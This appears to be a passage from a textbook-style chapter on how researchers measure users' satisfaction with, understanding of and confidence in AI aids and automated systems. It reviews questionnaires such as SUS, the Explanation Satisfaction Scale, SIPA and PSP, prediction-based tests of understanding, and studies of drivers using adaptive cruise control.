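Expectation-confirmation theory explains how expectations affect satisfaction. Richard Oliver developed it in consumer research around 1980, and Anol Bhattacherjee applied it to computer systems in 2001. In this theory, people form an expectation before using a system, then compare it with how well they think the system performs. If the performance meets or beats the expectation, they are satisfied and more likely to keep using the system. If Dana had a faster aid in her last job and Marek expected this one to be useless, the same aid will disappoint her and please him.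 A company could therefore raise satisfaction in this sense by promising less, without changing the product.

Liking is simpler, since a person can like a system that meets none of their needs. Contentment with an explanation concerns only what the system told the person about itself. Here is how Dana might answer one item of each kind:

| Meaning | Item | Dana's rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort and attitude | I was comfortable working with the aid | 4 |
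| Expectations | The aid was as good as I had expected | 2 |
| Liking | I liked the aid | 3 |
| Contentment with an explanation | I am content with how the aid explains its verdicts | 6 |

A researcher could report any of these as "satisfaction". One who used only the last item would count Dana as satisfied.

In practice, researchers use the term "satisfaction" even more broadly. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, counted 106 satisfaction measures in 73 studies of computer interfaces, including ratings of annoyance, fun, control, beauty and even trust. Only 12 of the 106 were standard questionnaires.

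### The System Usability Scale and the PSSUQ

The best-known standard questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke wrote in the 1980s. It has ten statements, alternately positive ("I thought the system was easy to use") and negative ("I found the system very cumbersome to use"), each answered on a five-point scale. The researcher subtracts 1 from each answer to a positive item and subtracts each answer to a negative item from 5, so that every item runs from 0 to 4. The researcher then adds up the items and multiplies the sum by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. For example, answering 4 to every positive item and 2 to every negative one gives a score of 75. The score is not a percentage. The average across many published studies is about 68, so 60 is a rather poor score.

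Most SUS items are about ease, complexity and learning, and none contains the word "satisfied". One item, "I felt very confident using the system", is about working with the system, so it does not measure self-confidence.

As with trust and distrust, researchers have disputed whether the SUS measures one factor or two. Lewis and Sauro reported in 2009 that its items formed two factors, usability and learnability. In 2017 they concluded that the second factor probably resulted from mixing positively and negatively worded items.

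The Post-Study System Usability Questionnaire (PSSUQ) is longer, with 19 items on a seven-point scale and separate scores for the system's usefulness, the quality of its information and the quality of its interface. It comes closer to ISO's definition of satisfaction because its items cover comfort ("I felt comfortable using this system"), expectations (whether the system has all the functions the person expects) and overall satisfaction. Lower scores are better, because 1 means strong agreement. The full scale has an alpha of 0.96, which is high enough to suggest that some items repeat others. The main reason to accept the extra length is the subscales, which help a designer tell a confusing error message from an ugly screen.

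Neither questionnaire has an item on whether the system's output is correct. This omission matters much more for an AI aid than for a word processor. A chatbot with a single text box is easy to learn and pleasant to use whether or not its answers are true, so it could score very well on the SUS while giving bad advice.

### The van der Laan scale

Research on driving has a short scale of its own, which Van der Laan, Heino and de Waard published in 1997 as a measure of acceptance. The driver marks one of five boxes between each of nine pairs of opposite words, and the answers run from −2 to +2. Five pairs make up the usefulness subscale:

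- useful or useless
- good or bad
- effective or superfluous
- assisting or worthless
- raising alertness or sleep-inducing

The other four make up the satisfying subscale:

- pleasant or unpleasant
- nice or annoying
- likeable or irritating
- desirable or undesirable

The researcher averages each subscale separately. A warning that beeps whenever the car drifts out of its lane might score +1.4 for usefulness and −0.8 for satisfying. The designer would know to keep the warning but change the sound. If the two subscales were combined into one satisfaction score, the result would be near zero and would look like indifference.

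"Satisfying" here is close to liking, and usefulness is closer to whether the system met a need. The word pairs are short enough to answer at the roadside and fit most systems, although "raising alertness" makes more sense for a car than for a fraud-detection aid. The reason for a low score can't be learned from the ratings, so the researcher has to ask drivers what annoyed them.

### Single items

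Many recent studies of AI assistants use a single statement to measure satisfaction. An experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used "I was satisfied with this assistant", which participants rated from 1 to 7.

A single item can be enough to compare groups. Each person's answer contains some random error, but with 90 people in each group, as in this experiment, most of that error averages out in the group mean.

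A single satisfaction item is weak evidence about individuals. Researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha for one item, so they do not know how much of a person's answer is noise unless they ask again. Random error also makes correlations look smaller than they are. If the other quantity is measured perfectly, the expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the item's reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.50 shrinks to about 0.39. Three such items together have a reliability of 0.82, which gives a correlation of 0.45.

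A single item also leaves each respondent to decide what "satisfied" refers to. One may rate the speed, another the tone and a third the answer, and the researcher cannot tell which of these each person rated.

Writing several new items does not always produce a reliable questionnaire. Among the questionnaires whose reliability Hornbæk and Law could check, those that researchers had made up for their own study had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.74, ranging from 0.21 to 0.92. Standard questionnaires averaged 0.81, and none fell below 0.73.

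### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Researchers who study explainable AI mostly want to know about the explanation. Their usual instrument is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, developed and later shortened to seven items in *Measures for explainable AI*. People rate each item from 1 to 5. Adapted to the fraud aid, the items are:

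| Item | What it covers |
|---|---|
| From the explanation, I know how the aid works | Self-rated understanding |
| The explanation is satisfying | Satisfaction |
| The explanation has sufficient detail | Content |
| The explanation seems complete | Content |
| The explanation tells me how to use the aid | Practical use |
| The explanation is useful to my goals | Practical use |
| The explanation shows me how accurate the aid is | Knowledge of the aid's reliability |

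The scale is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. At a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, 35 people judged whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction with an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues kept the items that more than half rated essential or useful. The standard method counts only "essential" ratings, so theirs was more lenient. They dropped the only negative item, which was about irrelevant details, because many judges found it confusing. As a result, the final scale has no check for people who agree with every item.

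They also reported an alpha of 0.86, but the only answers they had described by that point were the experts' judgements of the items. If alpha was calculated from those judgements, it indicates that experts who thought one item relevant tended to think the others relevant too, which is not evidence about users' ratings.

Next, eight volunteers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but only marginally significant because there were so few volunteers. The scale's eight five-point items allow at most 40 points, so the volunteers presumably answered a longer draft. The test was easy to pass because the researchers had written the bad explanations to be sparse, partly irrelevant and in places false. Hoffman and colleagues called this a test of discriminant validity,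 but they did not test whether the scale measures something different from scales for other constructs, which is what the term normally means.

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) used an eight-item version, with an extra item about trustworthiness, in a larger sample of 196 people who had read about software that recognises handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy percentages. The other also saw and rated a map of the images the software was uncertain about. The two groups were about equally satisfied.

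Alpha was 0.75 in this study, which for eight items implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.27, so the items seem to cover rather different things. A percentage shows how accurate the software is but not how it works, and a map may do the reverse, so their different strengths could have cancelled out in the average score. Comparing the groups item by item could test this. The most useful finding for a designer came from open questions, where some participants complained that the map's background colours confused them.

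Satisfaction ratings also depend on which explanations participants happen to see. *Position* (Dodge and Burnett, 2020) describes a system that predicted whether offenders would reoffend and justified each prediction with similar past cases. For one person, 93 of 151 similar people had reoffended. For another, only 2 of 8 had, yet the system still predicted reoffending, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. Both explanations had the same design, but a participant who saw only the first would probably have been more satisfied with it, and most people see very few cases in a short session.

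### Satisfaction as a feeling of understanding

The biggest difficulty is that Hoffman and colleagues defined satisfaction with an explanation as a feeling of understanding, which is nearly the definition of self-rated understanding. The first item on the satisfaction scale is itself a rating of understanding, so a correlation between satisfaction and self-rated understanding does not show that understanding makes people satisfied.

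A reasonable argument for the definition is that explanations are meant to help people understand, so it makes sense to judge them by whether people feel they understand. Hoffman and colleagues proposed that satisfying explanations help people form a good mental model, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They recommended testing the mental model separately, so they did not treat a feeling of understanding as proof of it.

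The 2023 definition, in which users feel that they *sufficiently* understand, also takes the user's needs into account again. Marek may know little about the aid and not want to know more, while an auditor who knows a lot may still find the explanation inadequate. The scale still doesn't measure satisfaction with the system, though. If an explanation showed Dana that the aid is very bad at water damage claims, she could give the explanation the highest rating and stop using the aid.

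### The XEQ scale

Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, argue that older scales suit a single explanation, whereas people often need several, with follow-up questions in between. Their 18 items cover the whole exchange and fall under four headings:

| Dimension | What it covers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Gaining knowledge or competence | "The experience helped me understand the reliability of the AI system" |
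| Utility | Help with completing the task | "The experience helped me make more informed decisions" |
| Fulfilment | Meeting the person's goals for the explanation | "The experience was satisfying" |
| Engagement | Quality of the interaction | "I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner" |

This division would solve the older scale's problem of definition. A person could report learning a lot (learning) but not getting what they came for (fulfilment).

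It is unclear whether people make that distinction. In the main test, 238 participants took the role of a student choosing courses or a person applying for welfare, and saw either good or deliberately poor explanations. Participants gave the good explanations an average score of 71 out of 90 and the poor ones 58, so the total score is sensitive to quality. But Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, and an exploratory analysis suggested that one strong factor underlies all 18 items.

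The researchers assigned items to the four dimensions by discussion. They reported that each item loaded strongly on its own dimension, but not whether four factors fitted the answers better than one. Several loadings were above 1, which suggests that they were not standardized, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 is meant for standardized loadings. For now, the total score has better support than the separate scores for the four dimensions.

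The total score combines trust, satisfaction and understanding, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to measure them separately. One item is about building trust in the AI system, another about confidence in using it, and another about understanding how it works. The mixture does no harm for Wijekoon and colleagues, who wanted to know whether an exchange went well.

### When satisfied users do worse

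Users' satisfaction with a system does not always match how well they perform with it. *Measuring usability* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) reviewed 57 studies that measured both preference and performance. In about 75 percent of them, people preferred the system they performed best with. In the remaining quarter, a designer who relied on users' preferences would have chosen a system they performed less well with.

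Hornbæk and Law asked researchers for their raw data so they could calculate the strength of the relation as well as its direction. Satisfaction correlated at 0.16 with effectiveness, such as making few errors, and at 0.20 with efficiency, such as finishing quickly. Satisfaction ratings therefore accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in effectiveness. Still, more than 80 percent of the correlations were positive, and people made errors about 13 percent of the time with interfaces they preferred and 18 percent with the others.

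These two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Nielsen and Levy compared whole systems, so differences between individual users averaged out. Hornbæk and Law mostly compared individual users and tasks, where those differences are much larger than a modest effect of the system. Satisfaction can therefore be a fair guide to which of two interfaces is better, even when it is a very poor guide to which of two users did better.

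Unreliable questionnaires explain little of the weak correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness. Correcting for an alpha of 0.74 would raise it only from 0.16 to 0.19. When people give their ratings probably matters more. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) reports much stronger correlations in data from industry usability tests. According to Sciweavers, an index of research papers, they ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 across 90 tests when measured for each task. With ratings from the end of the test instead, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.24, about what Hornbæk and Law had found. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* (Raghavan and Perlman, 2000) also reports that the gap between preference and performance can depend on whether people give ratings during use or afterwards. Satisfaction ratings given after use are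 therefore an especially weak sign of how well the work went.

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary interfaces, and Hornbæk and Law excluded driving and flying. Users of an AI assistant often cannot see its mistakes, which is a further reason to expect a gap. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, for example, 180 participants each consulted an assistant on three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. One of the three recommendations met every stated requirement. The other two each broke one, as when a recommended lock would take two weeks to arrive but the deadline was one week.

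| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The group that answered questions was more satisfied and accepted more plans that broke a requirement. Participants rated their satisfaction before the researchers revealed the errors, so the ratings could reflect only errors they had noticed themselves. When they had not noticed an error, they accepted the paragraph containing it 92 percent of the time.

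The group also accepted more of the correct recommendations, by about the same margin. The questions seem to have made people less critical in general without making them much worse at telling good plans from bad. Participants who answered questions named fewer of the errors in their requests for changes, 30 percent against 38, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference in satisfaction was small and only just significant. Nobody had to use the lock they chose, so people might check more carefully at home.

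Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which designs that made people stop and think reduced over-reliance on AI advice but received less favourable ratings. A company that tuned its assistant only to raise satisfaction would tend to remove those designs.

### What satisfaction tells a designer that trust does not

Satisfaction ratings predict what people will choose better than they predict effectiveness. In ten studies that measured both satisfaction and preference, Hornbæk and Law found an average correlation of 0.49 between the two, three times the correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness. Designers need to know what people will choose if people are free to stop using the system.

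Satisfaction ratings can also reflect an improvement that trust ratings do not. In the smart lock experiment, ratings on the three S-TIAS trust items did not differ significantly between the groups. Yet the people who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements better, and they asked for changes to suit their taste in 11 percent of cases, against 19 percent for the others. Their higher satisfaction was partly justified because the plans fit their preferences better, even when the plans contained an error.

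Dana would probably rate the aid as useful but annoying on the van der Laan scale. The PSSUQ could help the designer tell whether the annoyance comes from the interface or from the information on the screen.

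## Measuring understanding by self-report and by prediction

Marek rates his understanding of the fraud aid at 6 out of 7 and Dana rates hers at 5, yet Dana correctly predicts 18 of its 20 verdicts and Marek only 11. The two measures rank them in opposite orders. Before choosing between the measures, a researcher has to decide what there is to understand about the aid.

### How it works, what it will do and where it fails

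An assessor might know how the aid works, for example that it compares the repair bill with typical prices and adds points for a handwritten receipt. She might know what it will do next, such as mark the claim on her screen. She might also know where it fails, for example that it marks claims from honest customers whose garage writes receipts by hand.

How much a person needs to understand depends on their job. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on evaluating explainable AI, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) contrast a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows what happens inside it and can repair it. Like the driver, Dana needs to know how to operate the system.

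Prediction is the usual test of understanding because people use a mental model to form expectations. If Dana expects the aid to miss a certain kind of fraud, she can check those claims herself. Many people also seem to count prediction as part of understanding. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability unprompted.

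But people can predict a system without knowing its mechanism. Suppose Dana has noticed that the aid marks most claims from one rural district. It marks them because they have handwritten receipts, which are common there, and doesn't use the district at all. Her predictions will be good until someone from that district sends in a printed receipt. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a similar result from Berry and Broadbent (1988), who found that people can control a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it is limited or even wrong.

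People can also understand a system and still fail to predict what it will do. Someone who knows exactly how a die works still can't predict the next throw. If a system behaves partly at random, even its designer will fail some prediction tests.

### The SIPA scale

The simplest way to measure self-rated understanding is a single item, such as "I understand the admission algorithm". The Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale has six. It follows a theory of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, in which people first perceive what matters around them, then understand it, and then predict what will happen. Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, apply these steps to what a system does with information. In translation, the German items are:

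| Facet | Items |
|---|---|
| Transparency | It was transparent to me what information the system collected |
| | I could recognise the information that the system was able to capture |
| Understandability | I could understand how the collected information led to the result |
| | I could follow how the system processed information |
| Predictability | With the information available to me, I could foresee the result |
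| | I could predict how the system would process information |

People answer from 1 to 6, and the score is the average of their answers. Researchers can also average each pair separately, which can help a designer because a user may know what data an app collects without knowing what the app does with it.

Schrills and colleagues gave the scale to 317 users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and to 230 Spotify users who had created a radio station from a song. Cronbach's alpha was 0.93 for the app users and 0.91 for the Spotify users. The Spotify users also completed a plain-language version, and their scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.52. One would expect a much higher correlation when the same people rate the same feature in the same session, so the wording of the items evidently matters a lot. The paper prints identical English items for both versions, apparently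 by mistake, so researchers who want to use the scale in English should check which version they have.

SIPA measures how well informed people feel, and neither study tested whether users were right about the system. In *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*, Schrills (2025) also applied the concept to automated insulin delivery, where a patient who wrongly feels well informed could be harmed.

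### The Perceived System Predictability scale

Only two of the six SIPA items are about prediction. Schuff and colleagues wanted a scale that covers nothing else, and defined perceived predictability as how far a user feels able to predict a system's behaviour. Their theory distinguishes two reasons why prediction can fail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having seen enough of the system, and more experience reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the system, and no amount of experience removes it. The scale has a pair of items for each, and a third pair for "effective" predictability, the overall feeling of being able to predict:

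| Facet | What the items cover |
|---|---|
| Effective | Whether the system is predictable |
| | Whether the person can tell which responses are likely |
| Epistemic | Whether the person has seen enough responses to make predictions |
| | Whether earlier responses tell the person what to expect |
| Aleatory | Whether the system follows a consistent pattern |
| | Whether the person can tell why the system decides as it does |

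Each item is a statement, and people rate their agreement with it from 1 to 7. In the paper's scoring example, someone gives 4 and 5 to the effective items, 3 and 3 to the epistemic items, and 6 and 5 to the aleatory items. The total score is the average of all six, 4.3. The facet scores are 4.5, 3.0 and 5.5, so this person thinks the system is consistent but has not seen enough of it. More practice should help, though it would help much less if the epistemic and aleatory scores were swapped.

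Schuff and colleagues started with 60 items and cut the list after six experts rated it and 25 online workers explained in their own words what the items meant. They chose the final six using data from 200 people, who saw how a fictional classifier sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. Some participants saw a consistent classifier, and others saw one that gave the same shape different labels. Scores were about two points higher for the most predictable version than for the most random one, so people notice randomness when it is obvious. Doubling the number of examples raised the score by only half a point, a difference that could be due to chance.

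The facets are hard to separate. They correlated at 0.88 to 0.90, and a model with one factor fitted the answers about as well as a model with three. The three-factor model also estimated a slightly negative variance for the effective facet, which is impossible and usually means that a model has more factors than the data support. The item about reasons sounds more like a measure of knowing how the system works than of an absence of randomness. For now, the total score is safer to use than the separate facet scores.

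A higher score is not always better for the user. One worker told the team that an overly predictable system would be pointless. People use a chatbot partly because they do not know what it will write.

### Predicting new cases

The commonest test of understanding is forward prediction. For the fraud aid, it would go like this:

1. The assessor works with the aid, or studies examples of claims and verdicts.
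2. The researcher shows new claims and hides the aid's verdicts.
3. For each claim, the assessor predicts whether the aid will mark it and says how sure they are.
4. The researcher compares the predictions with what the aid does.

The assessor has to predict the aid's verdict even when they think it is wrong. If the aid would mark an honest claim, "marked" is the correct answer. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends asking people to explain their predictions as well, which can reveal someone like Dana who relies on the wrong clue.

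With two possible answers, a person who guesses will get about half of them right. To correct for this, a researcher can use the formula

corrected score = (proportion correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. Dana predicted 90 percent of the verdicts, so her corrected score is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80. Marek predicted 55 percent and scores 0.10. Even that may flatter him, because someone who tossed a coin for each of the 20 claims would do at least as well as Marek about 41 percent of the time. They would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time, so a score of 15 would be fairly good evidence of some knowledge.

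Chance is one half only when the aid marks half of the claims. If the aid marked only 2 of the 20 claims, a person who always predicted "not marked" would get 18 right, the same as Dana, without knowing anything else about the aid. The researcher should then set chance at 0.90, which gives that person a corrected score of 0. An easier solution is to choose test claims so that the aid marks half of them.

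A person can also do well by judging the claims themselves and assuming that the aid agrees. With an accurate aid, this strategy can produce a high score from someone who knows a lot about fraud and nothing about the aid. To detect it, researchers can include many cases on which the aid is wrong. Suppose it is wrong on half of the 20 test claims:

| | Dana | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions where the aid is right | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
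| Correct predictions where the aid is wrong | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Corrected score | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Marek seems to expect the aid to be right nearly every time. If the test had contained only claims the aid gets right, he would have scored 90 percent.

Counterfactual prediction tests whether people know which details matter. The researcher shows a claim together with the aid's verdict, changes one detail, and asks whether the verdict would change. Suppose the aid has marked a claim that came from the rural district and had a handwritten receipt. The researcher could ask whether the aid would still mark the claim if the receipt were printed, and whether it would if the customer lived in the city. Dana, who thinks the district matters, would get both answers wrong even though she did well on forward prediction. Most small changes leave the verdict as it was,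 so the researcher should again balance the test, here between changes that alter the verdict and changes that do not.

### Knowledge questions and explaining back

Prediction tests can take a long time, and some failures are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Researchers can instead ask about the system directly, for example with the true or false statement "The aid takes the customer's address into account". Guessing gives half marks here too. Stumpf and colleagues advise analysing the results question by question instead of adding them up, because questions differ in difficulty. Two assessors with the same total may also have missed different things, and only one of them might have missed the aid's most expensive error.

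A good knowledge test also includes questions that nobody could answer from what they have seen, with "cannot tell from this" as an option, because otherwise it would miss people who unknowingly make up answers. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, participants often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, people took a graph of how an applicant's score would change with one detail as a measure of how important that detail was. A follow-up study with 316 people separately measured whether participants understood what an explanation showed and whether they recognised what it could not show. A chatbot that pointed out the limits of each explanation improved this recognition.

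In an explain-back task, people describe in their own words how the system works. The researcher breaks the answer into simple statements and compares them with those in an expert's account. *Measures for explainable AI* divides an expert's account of cruise control into six statements, for example that the control unit calculates the car's speed. If a driver gave three of the six, their account would be 50 percent complete. Researchers should count false statements too, since a driver who gave the same three along with three false ones would understand the system less well.

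An explanation task comes closest to testing knowledge of how the system works, but it takes time to score and favours people who express themselves well. Explaining something also helps people understand it, so researchers who use both tests should give the prediction test first.

The tests do not always give the same result. In a study by St-Cyr and Burns (2002), people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behavior. *Measures for explainable AI* therefore recommends using more than one method.

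### Feeling that one understands

Well before explainable AI became a field, psychologists knew that people overrate their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises their work as showing that people feel they know how things like zippers and bicycles work, but their confidence drops sharply when they are asked to explain them in detail.

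Studies of AI have found something similar. In Hase and Bansal (2020), people's ratings of whether an explanation showed them why a system had reached its answer did not indicate how well they could predict the system's answers. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found the same for trust ratings. In a study by Chromik and colleagues (2021), people who were given explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

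*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a more detailed test, in which the explanations were fully correct for some participants and only 70 or 55 percent correct for others. People in the last two groups were much worse at predicting the AI, yet 40 and 37 percent of them, respectively, agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59 percent of those given correct explanations. Ratings on five items adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but with correct prediction at 0.24 at most. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would therefore get consistent ratings but learn little about whether participants could predict the AI. The ratings did fall as the explanations got worse, but not by enough to reflect the decline in prediction.

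Self-ratings match tested understanding more closely in some studies. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), programmers who had written code with an AI's help rated how well they understood the code, and those who gave higher ratings did better on questions about it. They were rating their understanding of the code rather than of the AI, which may matter because programmers often discover that they misread code as soon as it fails to run, while users may never discover that they misunderstand an AI aid.

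People can also seem to underrate themselves. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) describes interviews with ten people who used a tool that estimated their risk of type 2 diabetes. Six of nine participants understood the risk information better than they thought, though one heavily overrated their own understanding. Findings like this depend on how hard the test is. If Marek rates his understanding at 6 out of 7 and gets 60 percent on a hard test, he looks overconfident. With the same knowledge, he might get 95 percent on an easy test and look too modest. Checking whether people with higher ratings also get higher scores is safer, because it does not require the rating and the test to share a scale.

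Ratings of understanding are a poor guide to knowledge, but they are still worth collecting because people's sense of how much they understand can influence what they do. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. Students who feel this way may give up on the better method, and a teacher who looked only at test results would not see why.

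### The sentiment-classifier experiment

Schuff and colleagues then tested how perceived predictability relates to actual prediction. They used a simple program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It looks up a score for each word, adds the scores, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. The program makes consistent mistakes that an attentive user could learn. For example, it labels "I do not like it!" as negative but "I don't like it!" as positive, because it handles contractions badly.

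The 200 participants were online workers in the US, the UK and Australia, split into eight groups of 25. One group saw the program's verdicts with no explanation, one saw them with a heatmap that coloured the important words, and one saw them with a bar chart of the same values. Another three groups had the same three formats and could also type in their own sentences. The last two groups saw no explanations, and their verdicts came from versions of the program that added a random amount to each word's score, medium for one group and large for the other.

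Each participant studied 20 examples of the program's verdicts, half of them wrong, and then predicted its verdicts on 20 new reviews. The program was wrong on half of these too, so a participant would get only 10 right by assuming that it read English like a person. Finally, participants completed the PSP and SIPA scales, a trust scale, and a scale for how much they enjoy thinking.

People felt confident overall that they could predict the program, with an average PSP score of 5.4 out of 7, but those who felt most confident were hardly better at it than the rest. The correlation between perceived predictability and correct prediction was only 0.05.

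Among people who could not type in sentences, the heatmap gave self-reported PSP scores about 0.3 points higher than the bar chart, although both showed the same information. Among those who could, the estimated scores were slightly lower for the heatmap. Neither format significantly improved people's predictions. One likely reason is that both showed how important a word was but not whether it counted as positive or negative.

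Randomness had the opposite effect. The reported estimates imply that it lowered correct predictions by roughly 15 percentage points, or three of the 20 reviews, but PSP scores did not change significantly. Part of the drop is probably unrelated to understanding, because nobody can reliably predict a random verdict, even if they know the rule well.

It is more surprising that people did not feel the difference, since participants in the shape study had noticed randomness. Schuff and colleagues suggest an illusion of explanatory depth. People may mistake their own opinion of whether a review is positive for knowledge of the program, but they have no such opinion about meaningless shapes. A simpler explanation is that the randomness was harder to see. Only two of the example sentences appeared twice, so participants had few chances to see the program give different answers for the same sentence,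 and they could easily mistake a random error for one the program made regularly. With only 25 people in each random group, the study could also have missed a small drop in PSP scores.

### Why a near-zero correlation became a significant result

Schuff and colleagues also report that PSP scores predict correctness, which seems to contradict a correlation of 0.05. This result comes from a generalized additive model, a regression in which each predictor's effect can be a curve instead of a straight line. In this model, people with higher PSP scores predicted somewhat better and people with higher trust predicted worse.

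One possible reason for the difference is that the relationships are curved, which the team mentions when comparing its results with earlier studies. But the fitted curve for PSP is only slightly bent, so the more important reason is probably that the model compares people with the same level of trust. Someone who trusts the program may assume that it reads reviews correctly, and so fail to predict its errors. People who trust it also tend to find it predictable (correlation 0.56). A high PSP score can therefore reflect real knowledge of how the program behaves, which improves predictions, or general faith in it, which makes them worse. These effects can cancel out in the simple correlation.

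An ordinary regression with two predictors shows how this works. The standardized effect of PSP on correctness, with trust held constant, is

(r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is the correlation of PSP with correctness, r₂ the correlation of trust with correctness, and r₁₂ the correlation between PSP and trust. Suppose that r₂ is −0.20. The effect of PSP is then (0.05 + 0.11) / 0.69, or about 0.23, even though its own correlation with correctness is only 0.05.

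This result deserves little weight. The model also included SIPA scores, which correlated with PSP scores at 0.86. That is about as high as the reliability of the two scales allows, so they measured nearly the same thing here. When two predictors are this similar, small chance variations in the data can determine which one shows an effect in the model, as PSP did here and SIPA did not. The effect of heatmaps on PSP scores calls for the same caution because it comes from a model that held trust and SIPA constant.

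Schuff and colleagues conclude that PSP predicts correctness but not the reverse. However, both models use the same answers from the same people, and a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do not establish the direction of the relationship. The team also did not test whether the model could predict the performance of new participants. A researcher who wants to know which of two users can predict a system still has to test them.

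The program was also much simpler than a modern chatbot. Schuff and colleagues chose it to guarantee that the explanations matched what the program did, and they do not claim that the effects would be the same size elsewhere.

### Drivers and adaptive cruise control

A driver who wrongly predicts what an automated system will do can crash. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car behind a slower vehicle, but it can fail to detect motorcycles, stationary objects or cars at the edge of the lane. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed people who had just bought their first car with this system. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity, published the study.

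Thirty-seven drivers took the same test six times over six months. It had 20 true-or-false statements, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 4, and three traffic scenarios in which drivers described what the car would do. Eight questions were about what the system does and 15 about its limitations.

| | First test | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on functions | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Correct on limitations | 57.5% | 65.9% |
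| Correct overall | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 4) | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The drivers knew from the start what the system does but knew much less about where it fails, and six months of driving helped only a little. The improvement on limitations was only marginally significant, while the rise in confidence was clear. Someone who guessed on the true or false statements and could not answer the scenarios would get about 40 percent on limitations. After correcting for guessing, the drivers' score on limitations rose from 0.29 to 0.43, and their score on functions stayed near 0.8.

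Carney and colleagues also grouped the drivers by their final scores and confidence. The largest group, 12 of the 37, got only 67 percent of the answers right but was nearly as confident as the best group, which got 91 percent right. Over the six months, these 12 drivers had become much more confident, while their scores had fallen slightly. The fall may mean little, because grouping people by their final scores tends to put those who did unusually badly on the last test into the weak groups. Their confidence is still worrying, since a driver who feels sure has little reason to open the manual.

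At the end, 27 of the drivers used a simulator in which the cruise control failed to react to a slow motorcycle, roadworks and a car at the edge of the lane. Test scores did not predict how soon drivers braked or steered, which the researchers attribute to the small sample. When they added drivers from an earlier experiment, described in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, people with higher scores reacted sooner in all three situations. But the earlier experiment had used screening and training to create one group with strong mental models and one with weak ones. The combined result is good evidence that thorough training helps, but weaker evidence that a few extra points on the test make an ordinary owner safer.

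Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared understanding with trust. Twenty-six people, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control, drove in a simulator once with the system and once without, and each time came upon a stationary vehicle in their lane. The risk of a collision was higher with the system on, even for experienced users.

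Among those users, the mental model of what the system would do in this situation was strongly related to the safety margin they kept. The reported correlation is negative, which makes sense if a high score meant a poor mental model. It does not prove that better understanding caused the larger margins. Trust had no detectable effect on how people drove, but with so few drivers, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

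Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues report that the failure also made the drivers' mental models more accurate but did not change their trust. A researcher who had measured only trust would have concluded that the failure had no effect.

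## Measuring self-confidence and what use of the system does to it

In one study, new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control became more confident over six months in their answers to a test about the system. Nobody asked them how well they thought they could keep a safe distance without it. Researchers use the word "confidence" for both judgements and for at least three others.

### Five meanings of "confidence"

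Here is one item for each meaning, written for the fraud aid:

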